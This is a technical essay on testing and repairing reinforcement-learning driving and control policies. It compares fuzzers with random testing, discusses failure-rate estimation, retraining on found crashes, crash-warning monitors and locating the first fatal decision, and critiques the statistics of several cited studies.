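These biases would be of little help in a search for collisions, because if every step costs 0 and a crash costs 1, the detour value stays at 0 until the run crashes. They suit failures such as driving in circles or arriving too late, which some CARLA tests count as crashes. A tester could take the distances from a route planner, but they would only be estimates, because a planner that knows only the map would count sensibly driving around a blocked street as a detour.

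## Fuzzing compared with random testing

The number of crashes a tester finds equals the number of runs completed times the hit rate, which is the fraction of runs that end in a crash. Guiding the search, whether with a density estimate or a neural network, takes time that random testing would spend on more runs. Guidance is therefore worth using only if it raises the hit rate by a larger factor than it cuts the number of runs.

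The factor by which a guide must raise the hit rate depends on the simulator. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, random testing completed a CARLA run every 18 seconds and a MountainCar run every 0.07 seconds. Suppose a guide needs half a second to choose each test. Raising the hit rate by 3% makes up for that time in CARLA, but in MountainCar the guide has to raise it more than eightfold. Böhme and Paul make the same point about ordinary programs in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*. Systematic testing has to make up for the time it spends analyzing the program, while random testing needs no such analysis.

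Which method performs better can also change during a campaign. *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (2024) compares random testing of ordinary software with methods that generate 30 candidate tests and run the one least like the earlier tests. Early on, the paper's own methods covered targets significantly faster than random testing in five of six programs. But random testing eventually overtook an older method of this kind because it ran many more tests in the same time.

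### How long a rare failure takes to find

If each random run fails with probability p, the chance that n runs find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. Roach, the driving policy that Kang and colleagues tested, fails in 7.2% of random runs, so the first failure takes about 14 runs, or four minutes. For a policy with p = 0.0000094, it takes about 106,000 runs. At 2,377 CARLA runs per 12 hours, that is 22 days, and a tester who stops then still has a 37% chance of having found nothing. A 95% chance of finding a failure takes 67 days.

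A fuzzer can find a failure sooner than random testing only if the reward, or another signal guiding it, gets worse as scenes get closer to causing the failure. Suppose a policy crashes only when five conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a wet road and a van in the next lane. If each condition holds independently in one in ten random scenes, random testing needs 100,000 runs on average to find a crash. The fuzzer starts from a scene where none of the conditions holds. Each mutation redraws one of the five, and the fuzzer keeps the mutant if its reward is lower.

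- If each condition lowers the reward a little, the fuzzer can collect them one by one. It reaches the crash after about 114 runs on average.
- If the reward stays the same until all five hold, the fuzzer keeps no mutants and never gets more than one change away from its seeds. It finds the crash only if a seed already meets four of the conditions, so it may do worse than random testing.
- If the reward falls for some harmless reason, such as a traffic jam, the fuzzer collects traffic jams.

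### What random testing says about the failure rate

Random testing can also be used to estimate how often the policy fails. Roach had 157 counted crashes in 2,377 random runs, a rate of 6.6%, give or take one percentage point. This rate is for randomly drawn CARLA scenes, and the rate on real roads may be quite different.

Random testing provides information even when nothing fails. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 3/n. After 2,377 clean runs, for example, a tester could be 95% confident that the policy fails in less than about 0.13% of such scenes.

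A fuzzer's results don't support either calculation. MDPFuzz's hit rate on Roach was 15.2%, but this reflects how well it searched as well as how badly Roach drives. The 3/n rule fails too, because it assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a fuzzer's clean runs may all be variants of a few harmless scenes. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias, because a fuzzer's chance of discovering a particular error rises as it learns from earlier inputs. They propose two classes of estimators to correct for it in program fuzzing.

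#### A search that keeps the estimate

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) both search for failures and estimate how common they are. Their example is a car maker that considers one at-fault accident worse than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that its car is good enough, the company would have to test-drive it for at least that distance. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence requires 300 million miles without an accident.

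(Their appendix overstates the difficulty in one place. It puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p runs at over 50%, but by the limit they give in the sentence before, the chance is e⁻², or about 14%.)

Their solution is to predict which starting states are dangerous before running the policy from them. A final policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they use failures from earlier in its training, when it was worse. The estimate works like this:

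1. During training, the program records each starting state and whether the policy failed from it.
2. A network f learns to predict the probability of failure from the starting state and the stage of training.
3. To choose a test, the program draws a random starting state x and accepts it with probability f(x)^α, where α is usually ½. If it rejects x, it draws again. This takes almost no time because the policy doesn't run.
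4. The program runs the policy from the accepted state. A failure counts as 1/f(x)^α instead of 1.
5. It averages these counts over all runs and multiplies the result by the average acceptance probability of random states.

Suppose the policy crashes in 1% of runs at busy junctions, which make up 1% of scenes, and never crashes elsewhere. Its overall crash rate is then 0.01%, so 10,000 random runs find one crash on average. Now suppose the program accepts junctions with probability 0.5 and other scenes with probability 0.01, which makes the average acceptance probability 0.0149. About a third of its runs start at junctions, so 10,000 runs find about 34 crashes. Each crash is weighted by 1/0.5 = 2, and (34 × 2 / 10,000) × 0.0149 gives 0.01%, the correct rate. The tester gets 34 crashes to study and a much more precise estimate of the crash rate.

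The estimate is right on average even if f is inaccurate, provided that f doesn't rule out any state from which the policy can fail. A poor f makes the estimate vary more. The square root in step 3 minimises this variation if f is correct and the outcome of a run is partly random.

To find a first failure as fast as possible, Uesato and colleagues use f more aggressively. They draw 1,000 or 10,000 random starting states, run the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat this until the policy fails. They tested both methods on a racing car in the simulator TORCS and on a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing:

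| Runs needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate, guided | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five policies. The other two give the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Including the time spent training the predictor, guided search found the first failure 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

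The humanoid's failure rate is close to that of the policy with p = 0.0000094. A tester would need over 300,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, which is more runs than its entire training took. Such rare failures also make it hard to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training, and random testing found no failures in 36 of them. Guided testing quickly eliminated the weak versions and selected one over three times as robust as the one random testing selected. Robustness rose and fell during training, so the latest version was not a reliable choice either.

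The racing car drove alone on tracks of varying shape and could fail only by hitting a wall, so the results show little about traffic. The method also relies on the final policy failing in much the same situations as earlier, weaker versions. If training has removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, f will give the new failures a low probability, so the program will seldom test them and the estimate will usually be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

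### Six methods with equal time

Kang and colleagues ran random testing and five fuzzers for 12 hours each on three tasks, repeating every campaign five times. All methods ran on the same hardware, and a crash counted only if a reference policy avoided crashing from the same starting state. They used the updated version of MDPFuzz from the replication study, where it had beaten random testing on six of seven tasks when both ran the same number of tests. A time limit is a stricter comparison because it includes the time MDPFuzz spends on extra runs to measure sensitivity.

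The table shows the average number of counted crashes, the number of test runs and the hit rate:

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.2%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.0%) |
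| Diffusion method | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.8%) |

On MountainCar, MDPFuzz's hit rate was 44% higher than random testing's, but it completed 29% fewer runs, so it found only 2% more crashes, which is practically a tie. On BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search had by far the highest hit rate, three times that of random testing, but it found fewer crashes than random testing because it completed only 30% as many runs. MDPFuzz was the only fuzzer to find more crashes than random testing on either task.

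In CARLA, simulation takes up nearly all the time, so every method completed at least 80% as many runs as random testing. The ranking therefore depended on the hit rate, and three of the five fuzzers outperformed random testing.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance matters more as tasks become more complex. MDPFuzz fits this pattern, with a hit rate 1.4 times that of random testing on MountainCar, 1.8 times on BipedalWalker and 2.3 times in CARLA. The diffusion method's hit rate also rose relative to random testing, from just over half on the two simpler tasks to 1.2 times in CARLA. The other three fuzzers don't show this pattern. Quality-diversity search's hit rate fell from 3.1 times that of random testing on BipedalWalker to 1.4 times in CARLA, but its ranking improved because the CARLA simulator is so slow that the search's overhead no longer mattered.

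#### How certain the CARLA result is

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found an average of 134 more crashes than random testing over five campaigns, an increase of 85%. Its crash count had a relative standard deviation of 55%, or about 160 crashes, so a single run could easily find fewer crashes than random testing does. The average lead is slightly less than two standard errors.

The diffusion method's lead is only 31 crashes, but its results were much steadier, so the lead is about 3.6 standard errors and is the better established of the two. The results of quality-diversity search varied even more than MDPFuzz's, by 68%, so its lead could well be due to chance.

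Kang and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for MDPFuzz over every other method. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired campaigns by size. With only five pairs, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 6.25%, so they must have pooled the tasks or used a one-sided test. If they pooled raw counts, BipedalWalker would have had the most influence, because its differences run into the thousands. The significance test therefore adds little to the evidence from CARLA.

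#### Fuzzers that ran out of seeds

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz completed few runs partly because they stopped early. Both discard seeds so readily that they ran out of them within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on BipedalWalker. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of its five campaigns. It probably removes a seed once that seed has produced a crash, in which case a larger initial corpus would have produced more crashes.

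Running out of seeds doesn't explain the whole gap. Assuming CureFuzz used the full four hours on MountainCar, it would have found about 3,100 crashes in twelve hours at the same pace, still well below random testing's 5,731.

Early stopping also distorts one of the study's two measures of efficiency, the area under the curve of crashes found over time. Random testing's area in CARLA is 937, very close to the 942 that 157 crashes found at a steady rate over 12 hours would give (157 × 12 / 2). CureFuzz found its 1,045 MountainCar crashes within four hours, so including the remaining eight hours would give an area of at least 8,360 (1,045 × 8), but the reported area is 943. The calculation apparently ended when the fuzzer did, which lowers the score of a method that finishes early.

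The other measure is the average number of mutations needed for each crash. On MountainCar it is about one for MDPFuzz, quality-diversity search and SeqDivFuzz, and nearly 1,000 for the diffusion method. MDPFuzz ran 76 tests for every crash it found, so the measure can't include all the unsuccessful mutants. It probably counts only the mutations between a seed and the crash that descended from it. The hit rate and the number of runs are better measures of how much testing it takes to find a crash.

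### What the crash counts leave out

A tester who wants to fix a policy needs to find its separate weaknesses, and the number of crashes is a poor measure of how many have been found. Uesato and colleagues point out that a tester who knows the failure probabilities can make a policy fail fastest by running it repeatedly from the single most dangerous state. This would produce a high crash rate but reveal only one kind of crash.

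Kang and colleagues defend counting crashes as distinct whenever the start or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of different faults, misjudging the situation in one case and reacting too slowly in the other. That can happen, but the rule also counts 50 nearly identical collisions with one cause as 50 unique crashes.

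The CARLA totals also combine collisions with runs in which the car failed to arrive within 200 steps. This may favour MDPFuzz, since it keeps mutants with lower rewards, and a car stuck in traffic earns little. The table doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, so it's unclear how much of MDPFuzz's lead comes from stuck cars.

#### Counting clusters

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped similar crashes and counted the groups. They first compressed each crash's description to a few dimensions, then chose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer the points are to their own cluster than to the next one. They did this once for the starting states and once for the trajectories. These are the averages for CARLA:

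| Method | Clusters of starting states | Clusters of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion method | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 10.0 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of behaviour, with two clusters in every campaign. Kang and colleagues infer that its crashes are very similar to each other.

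The silhouette coefficient isn't defined for a single cluster. If each method's crashes were clustered separately, as the absence of any value below 2 suggests, then 2 is the lowest possible result. A method can score 2.0 because its crashes are all alike, or because they are spread too evenly to form distinct groups. An even spread would explain why random testing's starting states form only 2.0 clusters, which is otherwise odd for a method that draws its starts from the whole range. CureFuzz may score 12 because its starts bunch around a few seeds.

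The first explanation is more likely for MDPFuzz. In their replication of MDPFuzz, Mazouni and colleagues also found that the fuzzers' failures in CARLA were more concentrated than those from random testing.

A fuzzer that concentrates its runs on variants of one crash can miss other faults. Suppose a policy has a second fault that causes a crash in 0.1% of random runs. Random testing has a 91% chance of finding it in 2,377 runs. If a fuzzer makes 1,909 runs but uses 95% of them on variants of the first crash, only about 95 runs remain to find the second fault, and the chance drops to 9%.

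The clusters seem to correspond to real differences between crashes in at least some cases. Kang and colleagues examined four BipedalWalker crashes from two clusters. In one cluster the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it fell backwards.

#### A mismatch over SeqDivFuzz

According to one passage in the study, SeqDivFuzz had the most varied behaviour on BipedalWalker, with a score of 8, but the table lists that 8 under starting states. Its score for behaviour is 2.0, compared with 15.8 for random testing and 16.4 for quality-diversity search. Two other passages match the table, so the first passage almost certainly puts the 8 in the wrong category.

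The diversity results weaken the paper's general claim that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding diverse crash behaviour. On MountainCar, every method scored 2.0 for behaviour diversity. In CARLA, SeqDivFuzz scored 8.4 and random testing scored 6.2, but SeqDivFuzz's score varied by 57.5% between campaigns. In the statistical comparison across tasks, random testing, the diffusion method and quality-diversity search are in the top group for behaviour diversity, and SeqDivFuzz is in the group below. None of the methods differed significantly in the diversity of starting states.

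Kang and colleagues also found that the starting states behind different methods' crashes hardly overlap, so they recommend combining fuzzers. Combining them is sensible, but the lack of overlap is weak support if the states compared were mutated, because two fuzzers would almost never produce a state with exactly the same 66 numbers, even if they found the same fault.

Counting distinct bugs avoids some of these problems. *SafePlanner* (2026) reports a seven-hour comparison on the planning part of an automated driving system. Random testing found four bugs, all in the first three hours, while the guided method kept finding new ones and reached ten. The numbers are small, but they show that random testing can keep producing crashes long after it has stopped finding new bugs, a limit that crash totals can hide.

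### A learned tester that lost its lead

Even a comparison that includes random testing can be unfair to it. In 2023 Haq and colleagues presented MORLOT, a tester that uses reinforcement learning to control the traffic during a run. In CARLA it controls a vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather, and tries to make a driving policy called TransFuser break any of six requirements, such as staying in lane and not hitting the vehicle in front. MORLOT clearly beat random testing in their experiments.

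Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and found that the program had measured collisions differently for the two methods. For MORLOT it used the simulator's collision sensors. For random testing it registered a collision only if the computed distance between the objects reached zero. In most real collisions this distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the program missed them.

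They ran both methods 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours each time, and tested the random baseline with and without the sensors. These are the average numbers of violations per campaign:

| Route | MORLOT | Random, distance only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the same sensors, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly. Using distance alone, the program registered no collisions with the vehicle in front on any route during random testing.

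Giamattei and colleagues also found why MORLOT learned so little. It stores what it learns in a table with one row per traffic state, but it describes each state with 19 mostly continuous variables. The same state almost never recurs, so the table kept growing but was rarely useful. MORLOT also focuses on whichever unmet requirement currently earns the highest reward. After the easy violations, this was usually hitting a fixed object such as a traffic sign, because driving near one earns a good reward. None of the methods ever caused TransFuser to hit such an object, so MORLOT wasted the rest of its time.

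#### The redesigned tester

They then replaced the table with a deep Q-network, a neural network that can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, and gave it the single aim of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. On the straight and right-turn routes, the new tester caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. It had no advantage for the first 50 minutes, while it was still mostly trying random actions.

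The tester did significantly worse than random testing on the left-turn route because its reward was misleading. It received a reward of 1 divided by the distance between the two vehicles at each step, and a million for a collision. Collisions were rare, so it mainly learned to reduce the distance by steering the front vehicle back towards the ego vehicle. That manoeuvre also tended to cause collisions on the right-turn route, but on the left-turn route it reduced the distance without increasing the number of collisions.

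Random testing did well on the left turn because an obstacle is straight ahead at the start of the bend. Random steering commands to the left and right largely cancel out, so the front vehicle drives straight into the obstacle and stops with its tail in the ego vehicle's lane. TransFuser then fails to avoid the stopped vehicle.

In nearly all the collisions on all three routes, TransFuser hit a front vehicle that had stopped partly in the lane. The redesigned tester's doubled count therefore mostly reflects one weakness found more often. Giamattei and colleagues suggest making the reward more reliable by replacing the distance with an estimated probability of collision, which also accounts for the speed and position of every road user in the scene.

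## Using the failures to repair and monitor a policy

Fuzzing makes a policy safer only if developers act on the collisions it finds. They can retrain the policy on those collisions, train a monitor that warns when a drive begins to look like those that ended in a collision, or study a single crash to find the decision that caused it.

### Retraining on labelled crashes

Pang and colleagues repaired one of their five policies, the ACAS Xu network for aircraft avoidance, which they chose partly for its simple architecture. They took 13,600 frames from the crashes MDPFuzz had found and labelled the crash-triggering ones by hand with actions that would have avoided a collision. They added 13,600 frames from randomly sampled runs and trained the network further on both sets. In another 12 hours of fuzzing, MDPFuzz found 29 crashes in the repaired network, compared with 139 before the repair.

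The repair did not harm normal flight, as the average reward over 3,000 random runs without a crash was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after it. Serious damage is therefore unlikely, but a rise in rare crashes is still possible. Even MDPFuzz needed more than 1,000 tests to find each crash in the original network. If random starts lead to crashes no more often than that, doubling the crash rate would add at most two or three crashes to 3,000 runs, and the average reward would hardly change.

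Labelling is harder for driving. Several steering angles are often acceptable for the same camera image, and some frames come too late for any label to help. In the earlier example, where the policy brakes too late for a stationary car 90 m ahead, no action after 1.1 s prevents the collision. A person labelling that run would first have to find the last frame at which the car could still avoid the collision.

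### Retesting with other fuzzers

In the ACAS Xu repair, MDPFuzz both found the crashes used for the repair and measured the result, which tends to make a repair look more effective than it is. Suppose a policy has two weaknesses, each causing a crash in 1% of random scenes, and the fuzzer finds only the first. Retraining on those crashes cuts the first weakness's crash rate to 0.2% but raises the second's to 2%. The fuzzer now finds about 80% fewer crashes, even though the policy's total crash rate in random scenes has risen from 2% to 2.2%.

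Kang and colleagues checked for this in 2026 by retesting each repaired policy with all six of their methods. They used BipedalWalker because the same experiment in CARLA would have taken more than a month of training. For each method, they collected the crashes from 12 hours of testing and split them into single steps. They mixed 10,000 of these steps with 90,000 from the policy's original training data and gave each crash step ten times the weight of a normal one, so crash steps made up about 53% of the total weight. The crash data recorded what the robot did before it fell, but nobody labelled the actions that would have kept it upright.

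The table shows by what percentage the number of crashes found in 12 hours changed after each repair. A minus sign means fewer crashes.

| Crashes used for repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Diffusion method | SeqDivFuzz | Quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1 | −24.5 | −0.2 | −7.9 | +15.3 | −51.2 |
| MDPFuzz | −10.7 | −19.5 | −0.7 | −9.1 | +23.5 | −59.3 |
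| CureFuzz | +47.8 | +26.1 | 0.0 | −13.1 | +17.6 | −57.7 |
| Diffusion method | +27.6 | +15.3 | −2.4 | −14.1 | +17.6 | +2.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5 | −6.7 | −2.0 | −11.9 | −11.8 | −79.5 |
| Quality-diversity search | +15.1 | +30.7 | −1.5 | −19.5 | +22.4 | −41.5 |

When the same method retested the policy, it found 16% fewer crashes on average, and never more than before. When a different method retested it, the average drop was only 4%, and the number of crashes rose in 12 of 30 cases.

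Kang and colleagues highlight quality-diversity search, whose crashes gave the largest improvement when the same method retested the policy (41.5%). But retraining on crashes from four of the other methods reduced the number of crashes this search found by even more, so the figure doesn't show that its own crashes are especially good for repair. Almost any retraining seems to make this fuzzer less successful. Retraining a copy of the policy on normal steps alone would show how much of the drop is unrelated to the crashes, but the study reports no such control.

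I give the most weight to the random testing column. Random testing draws its starting states from a fixed distribution, and it found about 4,400 crashes before the repair, so a change of 8% is much larger than chance would explain. By this measure, three of the repairs made the policy safer and three made it less safe. The CureFuzz column is the least informative, because that fuzzer's supply of seeds limits how much its crash count can change. The SeqDivFuzz column depends on differences of only 10 to 20 crashes.

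#### Why SeqDivFuzz's crashes helped everywhere

Only repairs using SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes that each of the six methods found. The reductions range from 2.0% to 79.5%, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 17.5%. Kang and colleagues think SeqDivFuzz's crashes transfer well because it stops redundant runs early. On this task, its crashes were among the least varied in behaviour, so that kind of variety can't be the reason. Its starting states were more varied than those of the other methods, which may have helped.

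The sampling may also have affected the result. SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes, so each one supplied about 118 of the 10,000 steps, enough to show much of the run that led to the fall. MDPFuzz found 8,952, so each one supplied only about one step if the researchers sampled evenly across crashes. Repeating the experiment with 85 complete crashes from each method would separate this effect from the choice of fuzzer.

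#### New failures in place of old ones

Kang and colleagues also kept 1,000 random starts aside. The original policy failed on 16 of them. A regression is a start that the original policy handled and the repaired one does not:

| Crashes used for repair | Failures after repair | Regressions | Old failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
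| Diffusion method | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity search | 19 | 15 | 12 |

(The last column follows from the other two.)

Every repair fixed most of the old failures, but nearly all of the repairs caused about as many new failures. Random testing found 48% more crashes after the repair with CureFuzz's crashes, yet even that repair fixed 12 of the 16 old failures. Many of these failures were probably close calls, where any small change to the network can change the result. A developer who reran only the 16 known failures would think that all six repairs had worked.

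A thousand starts are too few to rank the repairs. The largest change, an increase from 16 failures to 26, is less than two standard errors. In the much larger random-testing campaign, crashes instead fell by 8% after the same repair. For a driving policy, the regression set should contain ordinary scenes that the old policy handled, and enough of them to detect an increase in failures that would matter on the road.

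### Letting the policy try again

Recorded crashes show a policy its mistakes. A developer can also put the policy back into the states where it did badly and let it look for a better way to drive. In 2025 Eniser and colleagues built this into the training itself:

1. Before training, a fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, one of which is easier than the other.
2. After every 2% of the training, their repeated-run oracle checks the current policy on all the pairs, and the bugs it finds go into a collection. A state that is a bug in several rounds goes in several times.
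3. Each training run starts from a state in the collection with probability p, and otherwise from a normal initial state.

Each run starts from a bug with probability p = α(1 − Δ), where Δ is the average size of the change in reward from one run to the next, after dividing all rewards by the largest. With rewards of 80, 100 and 90, the scaled changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.15. At the usual setting of α = 0.5, 42.5% of runs then start from bugs. If rewards vary more between runs, p falls and more runs begin from normal starts.

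The experiments covered six simple tasks, with five training runs each for the guided and the standard method. To compare policies of similar quality, Eniser and colleagues grouped them by reward and then counted the bugs:

| Task | State pairs | Bugs with guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Highway (simplified driving) | 1,000 | Clearly fewer at all reward levels |
| Lunar Lander | 1,000 | Clearly fewer at all reward levels |
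| Dynamic Obstacle (grid world) | 500 | Slightly fewer at all reward levels |
| Go To Object (grid world) | 500 | Fewer at the two highest levels, mixed below |
| Intersection (simplified driving) | 500 | Fewer at some levels, more at one |
| BipedalWalker | 1,000 | Fewer at some levels, similar at the others |

Guided training produced high-reward policies slightly less often, though it always produced some. Eniser and colleagues suspect that the method works badly when training is unstable, because a policy that practises on bugs may quickly forget how to handle the normal starting state. If there are few bugs, the policy may also overfit to them.

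The bug counts have the same weakness as retesting with one fuzzer. They come from the pool that supplied the extra starting states, so a policy could score well by learning those particular states without driving better elsewhere. Testing on a second pool not used in training would show whether the improvement carries over to new states.

#### Showing the policy a safe way out

Near a dangerous state, a policy may fail so often that it learns little from practice alone. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, add examples of success to its training. As in their 2022 work, they test the policy at boundary states and fuzz a successful run to get many others. For each failed test, they collect the steps from these runs that are near the failing state, and retrain the policy on a mix of those steps and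 its own experience. The share of examples in the mix rises gradually from zero to a half, so that the policy does not change too abruptly.

They tried this on agents playing Super Mario Bros. and compared it with training the agents for longer. Both used the same number of game episodes, which makes the comparison fairer than one with an unrepaired policy. Longer training did not make the agents safer, and in level 4 it could make them less safe.

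In level 4, the first round of repair fixed most of the failing tests but broke others, and overall safety fell. In level 3, almost every test passed after the first round, but the agents still earned little reward because they were dying at a point that no test covered. A second round, which added examples from around that point, raised the reward and kept test failures low. In level 4, a second round left just one test that still failed, in three of five repetitions.

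Repairing a policy near known failures therefore requires at least one measure that does not come from the same tests. In level 3, this measure was the total reward. For a car, it could be the crash rate in random traffic.

### Warning before a crash

A monitor watches the policy during a drive and raises an alarm when a crash seems likely, so that emergency braking or a human driver can take over. The monitor is useful only if it raises the alarm while a crash is still avoidable and rarely raises false alarms.

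Pang and colleagues built a monitor from the network's activations, which are the outputs of its internal units. They grouped 3,000 activation patterns from MDPFuzz's crashes and 3,000 from normal runs into clusters, and the monitor flags any new pattern that is too far from the normal clusters. For every policy, the area under the curve (AUC) was above 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is the chance that the monitor rates a random abnormal pattern as more suspicious than a random normal one.

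A score of 0.78 is low for driving. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal frames raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. The score may also be an overestimate, because Pang and colleagues tested on a random 20% of the patterns. No campaign found more than a few hundred crashes, so many of the 3,000 abnormal patterns must come from the same runs, and neighbouring frames of one crash could appear in both the training and the test data. Splitting by run instead of by pattern would prevent this.

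#### The last 25 steps

Kang and colleagues trained a monitor on BipedalWalker that needs only the observations and actions. It classifies windows of 25 steps. Crash examples are the windows just before a fall, and normal examples come from a random part of a successful run. Three in ten examples are crashes, so a monitor that always predicted "no crash" would be right 70% of the time.

The researchers trained one monitor on each method's crashes and tested each monitor on the crashes from all six methods. Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100% and was above 95% in 27 of the 36 combinations. In the worst combination, the monitor missed about 22% of crashes despite its 93.2% accuracy. Its false-alarm rate was 0.24%, so almost all its errors were missed crashes.

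I doubt that the high accuracies mean much for early warning, because the sampling makes the task easy. BipedalWalker runs at 50 steps a second, so the last 25 steps are the final half second, when the robot is probably already toppling and looks very different from a walking one. I am also not surprised that the monitors work across fuzzers, since robots about to hit the ground look similar however the fall began.

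In a car that makes ten decisions a second, 25 steps would last 2.5 s. In the stationary-car example, the collision comes after about 3.6 s, so the window would start at about 1.1 s, which is also the last moment the car could brake in time. The car would have crashed by the time the monitor had received the whole window. To prevent the collision, the monitor would have to detect the danger from the steps before 1.1 s, when the car was driving straight at a constant speed, and it would never have trained on a window like that.

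A better test would use windows that end one, two or three seconds before the crash, and compare them with both near misses and ordinary driving. It should also count false alarms per run. A 300-step run contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps. If the windows are independent and each has a 0.24% chance of a false alarm, nearly 3% of safe runs would cause an alarm, while this policy falls in only 1.6% of runs.

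#### How much time is left

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, measured the warning time directly. The SMARLA monitor uses the same kind of state groups and random forest as their testing method STARLA. The forest updates its prediction after every step, and the monitor also calculates a 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure. In the version that warns earliest, it raises the alarm as soon as the upper end of that interval passes 50%. The table shows the results for 1,000 random runs of each policy:

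| Task | Failures predicted | False alarms | Average steps left | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 | 57 |
| Cart Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 105 | 67 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 | 1 |

In the first two tasks, failure develops slowly and the monitor detects it long in advance. In the highway task, which is the closest to real driving, the monitor missed a third of the crashes, and more than half of its alarms were false. Its warnings came, on average, about three steps before the end of the run. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe them as early because 45% of the run remained, but the runs that crashed were short. Even at one second per step, three steps is less than the 3.75 s a car needs to stop from 30 m/s when braking at 8 m/s², though braking would still soften the impact.

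To require more certainty, the researchers raised an alarm only when the lower end of the interval passed 50%, but false alarms in the highway task fell only from 46 to 38. They suspected that the monitor had too little information, so they tried counting how often each group of states occurred in a run. Classification improved later in the run, but false alarms rose to 67.

### Finding the decision that went wrong

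To retrain a policy, a developer needs to know which decision to change. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use websites, proves that if a task is deterministic, has a step limit and can be solved from the start, every failed run has exactly one first fatal step, which is the step that makes the task unsolvable. The task can't become solvable again later in the run, because if a later state could be solved, the earlier state could have been solved by going through it. In the stationary-car example, the first fatal step comes at 1.1 s, when the policy coasts instead of braking.

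*Who Broke the System?* (2026), which deals with groups of language-model agents, uses a different definition. It picks out the earliest step at which replacing one decision with the ideal one, then letting the original agents continue, turns failure into success. The stationary car has no such step, because avoiding that crash takes at least three changed decisions. In other runs, the definition may pick out a decision that was not a mistake, such as setting off when waiting a moment would have let a lorry pass first and prevented the crash.

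For driving, I would look for the first fatal step, meaning the first decision after which a reference policy can no longer avoid the crash. In a deterministic simulator, a tester can find it by replaying the run up to some decision and then letting the reference policy take over. If the reference policy avoids the crash, the tester tries a later decision, and otherwise an earlier one. Halving the range each time takes about seven replays for a run of 100 decisions, or roughly two minutes at 18 seconds per CARLA run.

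How accurately the tester locates the fatal step depends on the reference policy. If that policy crashes from a state that a better driver could have escaped, the tester will place the fatal step too early. This does much less harm than placing it too late, because the crash can still be avoided from an earlier step but not after the fatal one. In random traffic there may be no single fatal step. The tester would then have to estimate the crash risk before and after each decision and look for the largest increase, which takes many more runs.

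*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) connects this kind of search to retraining for robots that handle objects. A model first reads about one frame per second of a failed run, plus frames where the movement changes, such as when the gripper closes. It then examines the suspicious interval more closely to separate the last normal state from the first clear evidence of failure. A separate repair attempt begins from each starting point the model accepts.

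#### When the car does not do what the policy chose

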